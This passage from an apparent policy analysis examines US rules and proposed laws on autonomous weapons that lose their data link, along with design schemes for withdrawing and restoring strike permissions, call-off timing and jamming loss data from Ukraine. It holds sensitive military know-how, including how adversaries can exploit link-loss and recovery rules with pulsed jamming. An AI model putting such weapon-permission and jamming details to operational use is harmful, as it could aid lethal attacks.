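The directive regulates autonomous weapons mainly by specifying who must approve them. Before formal development, a weapon needs approval from the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, its under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, these officials must verify that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment later change substantially, it must go through review again.

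Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". He has also pointed out that it does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each engagement. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgement before launch, when setting the area, duration and kinds of target. A weapon that has passed review may therefore select new targets after losing its link without breaching the directive.

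Pentagon officials have not always described the policy this way. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an official as saying that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with a policy that sets out how to approve autonomous weapons. The official may have meant only that a person launches the weapon and is responsible for it. If so, the statement is no assurance of how the weapon will behave after it loses contact.

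Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review because an operator supervises them. They include weapons that defend a base, a crewed ship or a deployed drone against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. They may select materiel, such as incoming missiles, as targets, but not people. By definition, the supervisor must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon has failed.

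Since the glossary counts jamming as a cause of failure, a supervised gun that kept choosing targets after losing its link would seem not to meet this definition, though the directive does not state this explicitly. A designer could comply by making the gun stop firing whenever the link drops, but an attacker could then disable it by jamming the link. The 2012 exemption covered only the defence of crewed bases and platforms, where a supervisor would often be close by. The 2023 edition extended it to weapons located elsewhere on a network and to the defence of unmanned vehicles, where supervision is more likely to depend on a long radio link.

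Commanders may not modify a weapon so that it operates outside its approved category. An operator would therefore need new approval to change even one stored setting if the change let a semi-autonomous drone pick new targets after losing its link. The open-source autopilots do not technically prevent such a change.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 edition of the directive did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 edition's waiver paragraph omits that restriction, but another part of the directive still requires a legal review of every such weapon. Congress has since included a provision titled *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* in the defence act for fiscal year 2026.

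In 2023, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review process or would do so, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The public therefore cannot tell from the review process whether the Pentagon has approved a weapon that selects new targets after losing its communications link.

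### When a weapon must stop or ask

A separate rule requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints that match what their commander and operator intend. If they cannot, they must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

For example, a commander might allow ten minutes for a strike on a truck, and only along one stretch of road. If the link fails in the third minute, the drone may still strike the truck on that road until the ten minutes are up. If the truck turns off towards a village, the drone has to break off even if time remains, because the truck has left the permitted area and the drone cannot receive new approval. A drone that has also lost satellite navigation may be unable to determine whether it is still inside the area. The directive does not address that uncertainty, but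 a cautious designer would treat an unknown position as a breach of the limit.

The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters most when the link is down. A weapon can seek input by sending a request that nobody receives, but it needs a working link to obtain input. Under the 2023 wording, if a weapon reaches its time or area limit while the link is down, its only lawful course is to stop. A sensible reader of the 2012 wording would also have expected the weapon to wait for an answer, but the newer text is less open to dispute.

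Link loss alone does not trigger this duty, so a weapon that is out of contact but within its limits can carry on. Much therefore depends on how tightly the commander sets those limits, and the directive gives no figures. A limit of ten minutes and one road will often stop an attack based on outdated information, but a limit of six hours and a whole district seldom will. The commander could also add a constraint to protect bystanders, such as breaking off if a bus pulls in beside the truck, but this would work only if the drone's sensors could recognise a bus.

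Once the weapon has terminated the engagement, its lost-link plan decides where the vehicle goes next.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on the use of AI in national security. It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. CSIS notes that it also requires a review of the directive every year after that. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) described the order as a sweeping revision of the guardrails on military AI.

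A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object to any rushed update. The memorandum's aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial or open-source AI. Gallego doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze what could go wrong. He credited the existing directive with keeping weapons within geographical limits and ensuring that people can terminate their use. He thought fewer safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops or on civilians in countries that host US forces. An adversary might provoke such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon, hoping that the host country would close its bases or airspace to the United States.

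Gallego asked for answers to six questions by 26 June. They cover friendly fire, hostile manipulation, civilian harm and briefings for allies, but none is about what a weapon should do when it loses its link. The question about manipulation comes closest, because an enemy with a jammer can choose when and where a weapon loses its link. If the weapon then starts selecting its own targets, the enemy has some influence over when that happens.

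Other advice on the revision concerns definitions. CSIS advises the Pentagon to treat the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security argued in July that the existing definitions should be updated rather than overhauled. The choice would affect link-loss rules because the definitions determine which weapons need senior review.

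The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though it may have issued one internally. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November schedule for a new headquarters that would bring together the military's drone programmes. The schedule includes guidance to the armed forces by 4 December and initial operations by 1 October 2027. The article does not mention the directive. Public documents do not show whether the Pentagon has restored the lost-communications rule, and the 2023 edition remains the latest public version.

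### The bills in Congress

Several senators introduced bills in June 2026 to put limits on autonomous weapons into law. The Pentagon could not rewrite those limits whenever it chose, as it can with a directive. Only one of the proposals whose wording on communications is discussed here would restore the 2012 rule.

That proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June. Its "degraded communications safeguard" repeats most of the 2012 wording and extends it from semi-autonomous to autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. After losing communications, such a weapon could engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. This restriction would apply even if the weapon had passed senior review, making it much stricter than either edition of the directive.

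The bill's wording is unclear on two points. The safeguard covers individual targets, specific groups and "general classes or specific types of targets" that no operator has previously selected. An operator might read this as permission to select a whole class in advance, such as one model of tank, and let the drone find examples after it loses its link. On a stricter reading, each tank is still an individual target that nobody selected. The bill also does not define when communications count as "lost" for a weapon that never had a link, so the safeguard might or might not apply to a radar-hunting munition like the Israeli Harpy.

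By contrast, U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would require fail-safes that let people take manual control when a weapon's autonomous functions are degraded or an enemy is jamming or deceiving them. Manual control is a good remedy when the software misbehaves but the communications link still works. If jamming has cut the link, the operator cannot take over, and the designer would need a backup link that the jammer could not reach in order to comply. The bill requires these fail-safes only "to the maximum extent practicable", which may excuse designers who cannot provide such a link.

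The Senate Armed Services Committee included substantial parts of Kelly's bill in its draft of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2027, completed on 10 June. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the committee's text would require that operators can supervise a weapon and intervene in or terminate its use. It would also require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, monitoring data for controllers and records of how the weapon selected its targets. The Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds, would check that weapons work as expected.

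The committee's text would also write the 2023 review process into law and set up a repository for incidents, including failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the Pentagon logged link-loss events there, investigators could compare how often different lost-link plans failed, which they cannot do from individual accident reports. Liang's account does not suggest that the committee restored the 2012 rule on lost communications.

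The committee mostly followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) sorts autonomous weapons into two levels, according to the danger to human life if they fail to act as designed. A designer would have to consider link-loss behaviour when assigning a weapon to a level, because an otherwise harmless drone may become dangerous when it loses human supervision.

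The bill that the House committee approved in early June tells the Pentagon to update its own policy and leaves more of the detail to the department. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*, an amendment covers AI that supports or influences decisions about force, from operational planning to recommendations on what to engage. The amendment is more about the advice people receive before they approve an attack than about what a weapon does afterwards.

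On 14 July, a vote to end debate on whether to take up the Senate bill failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. The record in LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) ends on 27 July, when the Senate was again considering whether to take up the bill. As of that date, the committee's rules on autonomous weapons were still proposals.

### Britain, France and the UN talks

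Other governments have published principles that apply to link loss but were not written specifically for it. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence accepts that this can mean supervising a weapon in real time or controlling it through operating limits that people set in advance. Losing the link ends real-time supervision, but a weapon that searched for new targets within preset limits might still comply, because those limits do not depend on the link.

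In 2021, the French armed forces ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as weapons that could change their own operating rules beyond a set framework and act without any human assessment of the situation. It accepted partly autonomous weapons under conditions. As in Britain, the question after link loss would be whether the weapon was still within the framework its commanders had given it. The 2012 American rule was narrower and easier to test because it depended only on whether an operator had already selected the target.

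Governments have been negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want regulation or a ban. A May 2025 draft, since revised, describes such a weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening in those tasks. It would also have states limit the targets, duration and area of an operation, much as the American duty to terminate does.

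Neither the British and French principles nor the UN description of an autonomous weapon mentions a communications link. Britain, France and the other negotiating states may still have rules for link loss, because armed forces usually put such details into technical requirements and rules of engagement, many of which they keep secret.

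## When may a weapon act again after its link returns?

Directive 3000.09 specifies when a weapon must stop or obtain more operator input, but not how its software should treat a restored link. The signal's return alone is a poor reason to let a drone attack again, because the link may fail again within seconds and the scene around the target may have changed during the outage.

### Separate permissions for separate actions

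A weapon need not lose every permission when it loses its link, because each action depends on different evidence. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher who writes for the Modern War Institute, separates the permissions to navigate, transmit, nominate a target (propose it to a person), track it, recommend an attack and carry one out. The table shows one way to divide these permissions for the drone that loses its link on the way to an approved truck.

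| Action | Evidence it depends on | Link lost | Link and satellite position lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | A position estimate | Yes | Only as far as onboard sensors can guide it |
| Film the area | A working camera | Yes | Yes |
| Track the truck | A steady view of it | Yes | Yes |
| Nominate another target | A clear view, and a link to send it over | Store it for later | Store it, marked as poorly located |
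| Attack the truck | A recent approval, a steady track and a position inside the permitted area | Only for as long as the commander allowed | No |
| Attack something else | An operator's selection | No | No |

Oktenli uses the term "degraded-mode floor" for the permissions that remain, and wants commanders to set them before the mission. A weapon that may no longer attack could still follow its target, move to a better position or relay data. Oktenli would also still allow attacks on some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but would require new confirmation from outside for others. That exception needs care, because agreement between sensors can establish that a vehicle is a tank but not that an operator selected it.

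In an earlier article, published by the Modern War Institute in June 2026, Oktenli argued that the permission check should sit outside the AI model that proposes the action. An enemy who can manipulate the model's inputs may also be able to make it treat an attack as authorised. A separate check at the point of action, ideally anchored in hardware, is harder to manipulate in this way. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a limited time and abort if no authorisation arrived. Oktenli lists four outcomes for the operator to understand: act, hand over to a human, hold or abort. Without a link, the system cannot hand over to a human, so it must hold or abort unless it already has permission to act.

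### Withdraw at once, restore slowly

Oktenli's August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute describes a loitering munition that has lost its data link. Its satellite position is unreliable, and smoke or decoys obscure its view, so the software has correctly withdrawn permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or the target track steadies for a few seconds. Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately," because if the software restores full permission as soon as one reading crosses a threshold, an enemy who controls the interference gains some control over when the weapon may fire.

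The proposal has four parts, starting with a list of the evidence each action requires. For an attack, the list might include working sensors, a confirmed target identity, a reliable position, recent data and distance from protected sites. Lawyers and commanders would review the list before the weapon enters service, to catch missing conditions before they lead to an accident.

Designers would then write separate rules for losing and regaining each permission. If any mandatory condition failed, the software would withdraw the permission immediately. To restore it, the software would need sustained good evidence, independent corroboration, fresh operator input or a combination of these. In Oktenli's example, one clean camera frame should not cancel out thirty seconds of corrupted ones.

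Under the third part, a restored permission lapses if the evidence that justified it changes before the weapon fires. Finally, testers would attack the recovery step, for instance with pulsed jamming.

Oktenli's requirement would make designers declare a recovery rule, but the numbers in it, including the waiting time, would depend on the mission. A short-range defensive system facing a mass attack cannot wait as long as a loitering munition near civilians.

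New operator input is the best of these grounds for an attack, because a person can look at the street again and re-estimate the harm. But the operator needs current video to do that. If only the uplink has recovered, the crew can order the drone to resume its attack without seeing the target. A sound rule would therefore require both directions of the link to work before the drone accepts a new approval.

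The wait should apply only to changes that widen what the weapon may do. An authentic order to stop should take effect as soon as it arrives, even if the link has been back for only half a second.

Oktenli's *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026) turns the idea into software. It computes a recovery score between 0 and 1 from five kinds of evidence: the trend in sensor trust, the integrity of the audit log, operator confirmation, the clearing of anomalies and the time since the system was locked out. The score determines which of four recovery phases the system enters, subject to guard conditions. Guard conditions matter in any scheme that combines evidence into a single score, because without them good sensor readings could make up for a missing operator confirmation.

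The evidence that such schemes work is still thin. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's research proposal to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, reports 350 simulated runs of a related design that reduces authority in steps. Of the actions taken, 3.4 per cent were unsafe, compared with 42.3 per cent under a simple on-off threshold. Oktenli designed both the scheme and the simulations, and had only proposed a physical trial of 75 runs with a $484 ground rover. The design's lowest level of authority disables the motors, which suits a rover but would bring down a drone.

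### Hysteresis and a flickering link

Hysteresis means using different thresholds for leaving a state and re-entering it. A thermostat might turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, because a single threshold of 20 would make it switch on and off constantly. Similarly, a drone's software might withdraw permission to attack when the link loses more than 10 per cent of its messages and restore it only when losses fall below 2 per cent. Between those figures, the permission stays as it was. Designers can add a dwell time, a minimum period for which conditions must stay good before the permission returns.

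Without these measures, a weapon can repeatedly enter and leave its attack mode when the evidence keeps crossing the threshold. Oktenli calls this fault permission flapping. If, for a minute, a link repeatedly fails for two seconds and then works for two seconds, the software withdraws permission to attack at every failure.

| Rule for restoring permission | Times restored in the minute | Total time with permission |
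|---|---|---|
| As soon as the link returns | 15 | 30 seconds |
| After one continuous second | 15 | 15 seconds |
| After ten continuous seconds | 0 | 0 seconds |

The first rule is symmetric because the drone loses and regains permission to attack on the same signal. Under it, the drone may attack for half of the minute, but its crew never has more than two seconds at a time to look at the picture, notice a bus and send an order. A one-second dwell time halves how long the drone may attack, but permission still switches on and off repeatedly.

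ArduPilot's default timeout is five seconds, so it would not detect a two-second gap. A drone that used this timeout to control its weapon would keep permission to attack for the whole minute. Permission to attack therefore needs a shorter timeout than the order to fly home. A drone need not abandon its mission over a two-second gap, but it loses little by holding off an attack for that long.

A dwell time delays the return of permission after a real recovery. If the interference ends at the end of the minute, the link has already been working since the 58th second. The symmetric rule has restored permission by then, but the ten-second rule restores it only at the 68th second. In those ten seconds, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 167 metres, perhaps enough to reach a tunnel or a crowded street. A short pulse of jamming every nine seconds would also keep permission from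 ever returning, which is one reason critics object that such rules reward jamming. A commander could shorten the delay by letting a fresh approval from an operator with live video take effect immediately.

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these effects in a simulation of a generic AI agent. The software combined trust, stability and risk into a score and used it to assign the agent one of six levels of authority. If the score dropped by more than 0.10 between readings, the software cut the level at once. It raised the level by one only after three readings in a row were at least 0.05 above the current level's upper edge. For comparison, a symmetric rule required three readings to change the level in either direction.

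When conditions suddenly worsened, the asymmetric rule cut authority in the same time step, and the symmetric rule did so two steps later. Over the 20 bad steps, the agent had more authority than its score justified for an average of 0.8 steps under the asymmetric rule and 9.8 under the symmetric one. Requiring more readings before raising authority delayed the first increase, which came after 9.5 steps with two readings, 10.7 with three and 11.7 with four. The symmetric rule took 17.1 steps, probably because it had often left authority at a higher level, from which the next increase required a better score.

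The asymmetric rule failed when Shihab and colleagues spread the same decline over 5 to 20 steps. It reacted only to sudden drops, so it almost never cut authority, and the agent had too much for 16 to 19 of the 20 steps. Under the symmetric rule, which compared the score with a fixed level, the agent had too much for about 10. The same weakness could appear when a drone flies slowly out of radio range or a jammer gradually raises its power. Cutting authority after either a sudden drop or a fall below a fixed floor might fix this, but the researchers have not tested that combination. Their signals were synthetic, and the six authority levels did not correspond to real permissions, so the delays cannot be converted into seconds for a weapon.

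### Approvals that expire

A restored link does not make an old approval valid again. Suppose a crew approves an attack on a truck that the software is following as track 7. The truck passes behind a building, and the software labels a similar truck that appears on the far side as track 12. If the approval belongs to track 7, it lapses, and the drone needs a new one even if the truck is the same. If the approval covers "the truck", the software has to determine whether the second truck is the same one, and a false match would in effect select a new target.

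An operator's approval of an attack can also depend on the software version, because a different version may recognise and follow targets differently in the same picture. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), a paper on high-risk AI agents in general, ties each approval to the versions of the context, rules, component, input and output that the reviewer examined. The system checks again before every action. In a medical example, the system finds that a medication list is out of date, fetches a new one and then refers the decision to a clinician. The equivalent for a drone would be to send its crew fresh video and ask them to decide.

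Designers still have to decide which changes should end an approval. Oktenli's list includes a new target track, position estimate, software model, set of rules or sensor frame. A camera produces many frames a second, so applying the list literally would cancel every approval before anyone could use it. A practical rule would need tolerances, such as allowing new frames while the track stays unbroken and no person or vehicle enters the danger area.

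Approvals can also expire. In *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, a preprint about military sensing systems that lose contact, Campbell (2026) proposes "authority decay". Command, legal and safety officials sign a package of permitted actions before the mission. The system then loses these permissions in stages, based on how long ago it last verified them with its base.

| Time out of contact | What the system may still do |
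|---|---|
| Less than 24 hours | Everything approved in advance |
| 24 to 48 hours | Sense, classify and report, but not recommend attacks |
| 48 to 72 hours | Sense passively and report its status |
| More than 72 hours | Protect itself and send a locating signal |

When contact returns, the system uploads its records, officials review any departures from the plan, and the system checks that nobody has altered its AI model. It regains its permissions only after these three steps. It may never change its own rules while out of contact.

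The scheme depends on a trustworthy clock, because someone who captures the system could set it back and restore expired permissions. Campbell therefore requires tamper-resistant timekeeping hardware. If a dead battery resets the clock to 1970, the system must drop to zero authority instead of treating its approval as new.

Campbell built no prototype, but estimates in the preprint that the permission checks would take about 15 milliseconds per decision on a small processor, give or take 40 per cent. The preprint applies the scheme on paper to a swarm of surveillance drones and a field of ground sensors, neither of which may attack by itself. This analysis suggests that small computers could run the checks, but provides no evidence that the schedule would prevent a wrongful strike.

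The suggested times would also have no effect on most loitering munitions. AeroVironment's product page for the current version of the Switchblade 600, *Switchblade® 600 Block 2*, lists a flight time of more than 50 minutes, so the battery would run out before the first reduction at 24 hours. Campbell allows planners to set different times for each mission. Approval to strike a moving truck might have to expire within a minute.

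### Calling off an attack

While the link works, operators of several loitering munitions can call off an attack after it has begun. AeroVironment calls this a "wave-off". According to the company's announcement, *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (ASDNews, 2020), an operator who sees non-combatants near the target can abort, then attack the same target or another one later. The current Switchblade 600 still has this feature.

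SkyStriker, an Israeli loitering munition, has a similar function. Its manufacturer, Elbit Systems, says in *Flies Like a UAS, Strikes Like a Missile* that the operator can send it back to loitering if civilians suddenly appear. Israel Defense's *Elbit Systems Unveils SkyStriker* reports that this is possible until two seconds before impact. Another Israeli manufacturer, IAI, told Janes that operators of its Mini Harpy can stop an attack "at any stage", which cannot be literally true because a diving aircraft eventually comes too close to the ground to pull up.

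According to AeroVironment's patents, a guided bomb can steer only within a cone that narrows as it falls, so it will hit something near its target whatever its crew does. A drone with a motor can break off, climb and return to searching. *Multimode Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (Miralles, 2015) describes versions in which the abort signal must arrive at least two seconds before the drone's closest approach. A later patent in the same family, also titled *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle*, says that escape becomes impossible about two to three seconds before impact. A human operator adds a further 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. SkyStriker dives at up to 300 knots, according to an Elbit Systems brochure (2022), and at that speed it covers about 310 metres in two seconds.

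The effect of link loss during the dive therefore depends on when it happens. Suppose a drone approaches at 185 kilometres an hour, the Switchblade's top listed speed. If its operator takes one second to react and the drone needs two more to turn away, the crew can call off the strike only because of something they see at least three seconds before impact.

| Link fails | Distance from the target | Time the crew loses for calling off the attack |
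|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds before impact | 510 metres | 7 seconds |
| 5 seconds before impact | 260 metres | 2 seconds |
| 2 seconds before impact | 100 metres | None, because it is already too late |

Links often fail during this stage. The War Zone's *Bolt-M Aims To Make Kamikaze Drone Attacks More User Friendly, Effective* explains that hills and buildings weaken the signal as a drone dives low, and that the target vehicle may carry a short-range jammer. The crew can therefore lose the ability to call off the attack just as the camera gives its closest view of the target.

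The software must then either finish the attack or break it off. Under the AeroVironment patent, a drone that loses communication can keep its current mode or switch to a preprogrammed one. The patent's example is a drone that continues homing and delivers its warhead without further input. The patent shows what the company designed for, but not how it configures the Switchblades it sells.

Anduril, an American defence company, is more explicit about its Bolt-M. Onboard guidance continues through the final approach even if the operator loses the connection, according to *Anduril Unveils Bolt & Bolt-M Drones*. The company's announcement in ASDNews, *Anduril Unveils Bolt & Bolt-M* (2024), leaves four decisions to the operator: where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike. The operator makes all four before the final approach, so losing the link at that point leaves them in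 place but prevents the operator from reversing the decision to strike. Army Technology describes SkyStriker as ensuring human oversight even when communications are unavailable. If the link is down, that oversight can consist only of earlier human choices, because the operator cannot send a cancellation.

An onboard check could preserve part of the ability to call off an attack. The AeroVironment patent covers a drone that compares successive camera images and breaks off if the scene changes beyond a set threshold. This needs no link, but a count of changed pixels is a crude substitute for an operator's judgement. Smoke could trigger it needlessly, and a child stepping into view might change too little of the picture to trigger it. Better recognition software could detect people and vehicles specifically, but it would still have to do so in the few seconds before it is too late to break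 off.

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, rejects the idea that operators must always be able to intervene. His example is a bomb dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. The munitions attack within seconds, so supervising each one would take 40 operators. Work argues that a blanket requirement could push commanders towards unguided weapons, which are less precise and can't be called back either.

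This is a good argument against requiring a call-off function in every munition. The argument is weaker for a munition that can circle for an hour after its crew approves a target, since much more can change in that time and the crew has longer to notice. Work also describes LOCAAS, an American weapon that could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared it would attack the wrong things, especially on longer searches over wider areas. A data link would have let operators intervene, but it would have raised the cost and given an enemy something to jam.

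## What missions does returning, loitering or aborting cost?

A limit on link-loss behaviour prevents a mission from succeeding only if the vehicle could have completed it alone. According to CSIS, most of today's unmanned systems fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose their link. In those cases jamming causes the loss of the drone, and a rule telling it to return or abort causes no further loss. Loss figures from Ukraine therefore show how often such rules might matter, but the number of missions lost to the rules depends on what each drone could have done without its crew.

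### How many drones jamming stops

The most useful count is in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), by a former Slovak officer who served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view attack drones in the Donbas. The table shows the results of the team's sorties. Its last row is the remainder, assuming the other categories do not overlap.

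| Result of the sortie | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| The drone hit its target and exploded | 43% |
| The drone hit its target but did not explode | About 10% |
| Enemy jamming brought the drone down | 31% |
| Friendly jamming, switched on without warning, brought it down | About 3% |
| Another drone's signal interfered | At least 3% |
| Everything else, such as misses and flat batteries | About 10% |

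At least 37 sorties in 100 therefore failed because interference drowned out the radio link. The drones had no satellite receiver, compass or inertial navigation, so none of these failures came from losing satellite navigation. Pilots steered by what they saw and by a navigator's spoken directions. Hills and buildings also blocked the link, but Jajcay gives no separate figure for those failures, or for drones that soldiers shot down.

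The percentages leave out requests that the team declined because of weather, technical faults or interference. Including them lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 per cent, which implies that the team declined three to five requests in ten. Jamming therefore prevents some missions without causing the loss of a drone.

One team's record can't be generalized to the whole front. Jajcay's commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where enemy jammers were almost certainly working, which raised the losses. Radios have also changed since then. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's Australian Army study drawing on 38 interviews, reports that first-person-view drones used two main bands in 2023, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies ranging from 300–400 megahertz up to 1,200 megahertz, and newer digital links hop between frequencies. Jammers along the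 front do not cover that whole range, so some drones get through.

Military units publish more dramatic numbers, but with less explanation. 7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) claims that the Ukrainian corps suppresses "up to 95%" of enemy drones by electronic warfare. This is a best-case figure with no stated method, and it combines small quadcopters, attack drones and fixed-wing aircraft. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot* gives a count of about 37 drones a day, but calculating a loss rate would also require the number of drones Russia flew past the unit.

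Loss figures for long-range attack drones mostly concern causes other than a lost link. Russia launched 1,567 drones at Ukraine on 13 and 14 May 2026, and the Ukrainian Air Force reported that it shot down or suppressed 1,473 of them, or 94 per cent. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* quotes a defence ministry adviser who credited interceptor drones with about 30 per cent. The Air Force total does not show how many of the rest gunners hit and how many jammers sent astray. Many long-range drones follow a stored route, so a jammer usually attacks their satellite navigation and may have no control link to block. The same applies to an outdated estimate for Shahed-type drones in Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*.

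Jajcay's 37 per cent is therefore the best recent figure for link loss alone, but it describes cheap drones that had no instruction to return and could not have followed one.

### What each rule would cost in 100 sorties

Better-equipped drones can fly home or guide themselves to a target, so the number that attack depends on the rule they follow after losing their link. Suppose an army launches 100 single-use attack drones of this kind. Forty keep their link and attack. The other 60 lose it, 30 before anyone has approved a target and 30 afterwards. If drones that lose their link must abort, only the first 40 attack. If they may finish attacks on approved targets, 70 attack. If they may also select new targets, and always find one, all 100 attack.

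The number of attacks is only part of the result, because some attacks hit the wrong target and some drones that turn back can fly again. The rates below are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose that 5 per cent of attacks hit the wrong target when the link works, 10 per cent when a drone finishes an approved attack alone, and 30 per cent when it selects its own target. Suppose also that two-thirds of the drones that turn back get home.

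| Rule after link loss | Attacks | Right target | Wrong target | Drones recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abort | 40 | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Finish approved attacks | 70 | 65 | 5 | 20 |
| Select new targets as well | 100 | 86 | 14 | 0 |

Letting drones finish approved attacks adds 27 correct strikes, but it also adds 3 wrong ones, and the army recovers 20 fewer drones. Letting them select new targets as well adds only another 21 correct strikes and 9 more wrong ones, and the army recovers no drones.

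These results depend heavily on the figure of 60 lost links. If L sorties in 100 lose their link, and a share s of those do so before approval, the three rules give 100 − L, 100 − sL and 100 attacks. With Jajcay's figure of 37 lost links, half of them before approval, that makes 63, about 82 and 100. But an even split is probably wrong for that team, because most of its sorties went after targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit, so people had usually picked the target before take-off. As s approaches zero, finishing approved attacks recovers nearly all the attacks lost to jamming, and selecting new targets adds almost none.

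To decide between attacking and turning back, a commander has to put some value on each outcome. Let V be the value of a correct strike, H the harm from a wrong one and D the value of a recovered drone. Let q be the chance that the attack goes wrong and r the chance that a drone which turns back gets home. Attacking without the link is worth more than turning back if

(1 − q)V − qH > rD,

which is the same as

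q < (V − rD) / (V + H).

If a wrong strike does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, and the drone is too cheap to matter, the break-even error rate is 1/5, or 20 per cent. With the invented rates, finishing an approved attack falls below this limit, at 10 per cent, and selecting a new target exceeds it, at 30 per cent. The limit is lower for an expensive drone. If D is nine-tenths of V and r is two-thirds, it falls to 8 per cent, and the drone should return rather than finish even the approved attack. D has little effect for an aircraft such as the Reaper, which fires a missile and then flies home.

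The condition also assumes that searching drones always find something to hit. If only a fraction a of them do, and the rest run out of power and crash, the left-hand side becomes a[(1 − q)V − qH]. Selecting new targets then looks even worse, except where targets are plentiful.

V should count only what the drone adds over the next-best weapon. Jajcay estimated that a sortie used about $500 of materiel, while a mortar shell cost less than $100, and that only a single-digit percentage of missions achieved something other weapons could not. Aborting one of the other missions would have done an army little harm beyond a delay. V is much higher when the target is a missile launcher that will drive away before any other weapon can reach it.

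The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians whatever the values in the inequality, so the inequality can be used only to compare rules that are already lawful.

### When a surveillance drone should stay

The inequality treats link loss as a single decision, but a drone that can wait must make the same choice again every minute. *Optimal Lost-Link Policies for Unmanned Aircraft* (Kim, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) works out how an unarmed drone should make these repeated choices while it watches a wildfire with crewed aircraft flying nearby.

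In their model, the drone earns a reward for as long as it continues its surveillance, but the longer it stays, the more it risks a malfunction or a collision with a crewed aircraft. Waiting is more attractive because the link may come back. Even a restored link does not guarantee safety, because the model treats the drone's pilot as "boundedly rational", meaning that the pilot generally chooses sensibly but can make mistakes. The policy therefore has to allow for human error later in the flight.

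An example with invented numbers shows the kind of policy that results. Each minute of surveillance earns a reward of 1, and a collision carries a penalty of 10,000. If staying another minute adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of collision, the expected penalty is 0.5, which is less than the reward, so the drone should stay. If more firefighting aircraft arrive and the chance rises to 1 in 5,000, the expected penalty rises to 2 and the drone should leave, but a fixed timer would not account for the added risk.

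Kim and colleagues found their policies by Monte Carlo simulation, running a model many times with random events and averaging the results. Because collisions hardly ever occur in ordinary runs, they used multilevel splitting, which copies the runs that come close to a collision and continues each copy separately. If one run in 100 brings two aircraft within a kilometre, one in 100 of those brings them within 100 metres and one in 100 of those ends in a collision, the overall chance of a collision is one in a million. The computer can estimate each of these steps from a manageable number of runs. Splitting made the estimates converge at a 25 per cent higher rate. This figure describes the computation, not any change in the drone's collisions or completed missions.

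The study supports flexible rules over fixed ones where someone can estimate the risks. Over a wildfire, the link fails for reasons unrelated to the drone's mission, but an enemy can choose when to cut it and will learn from how the drone responds.

### Predictable routes

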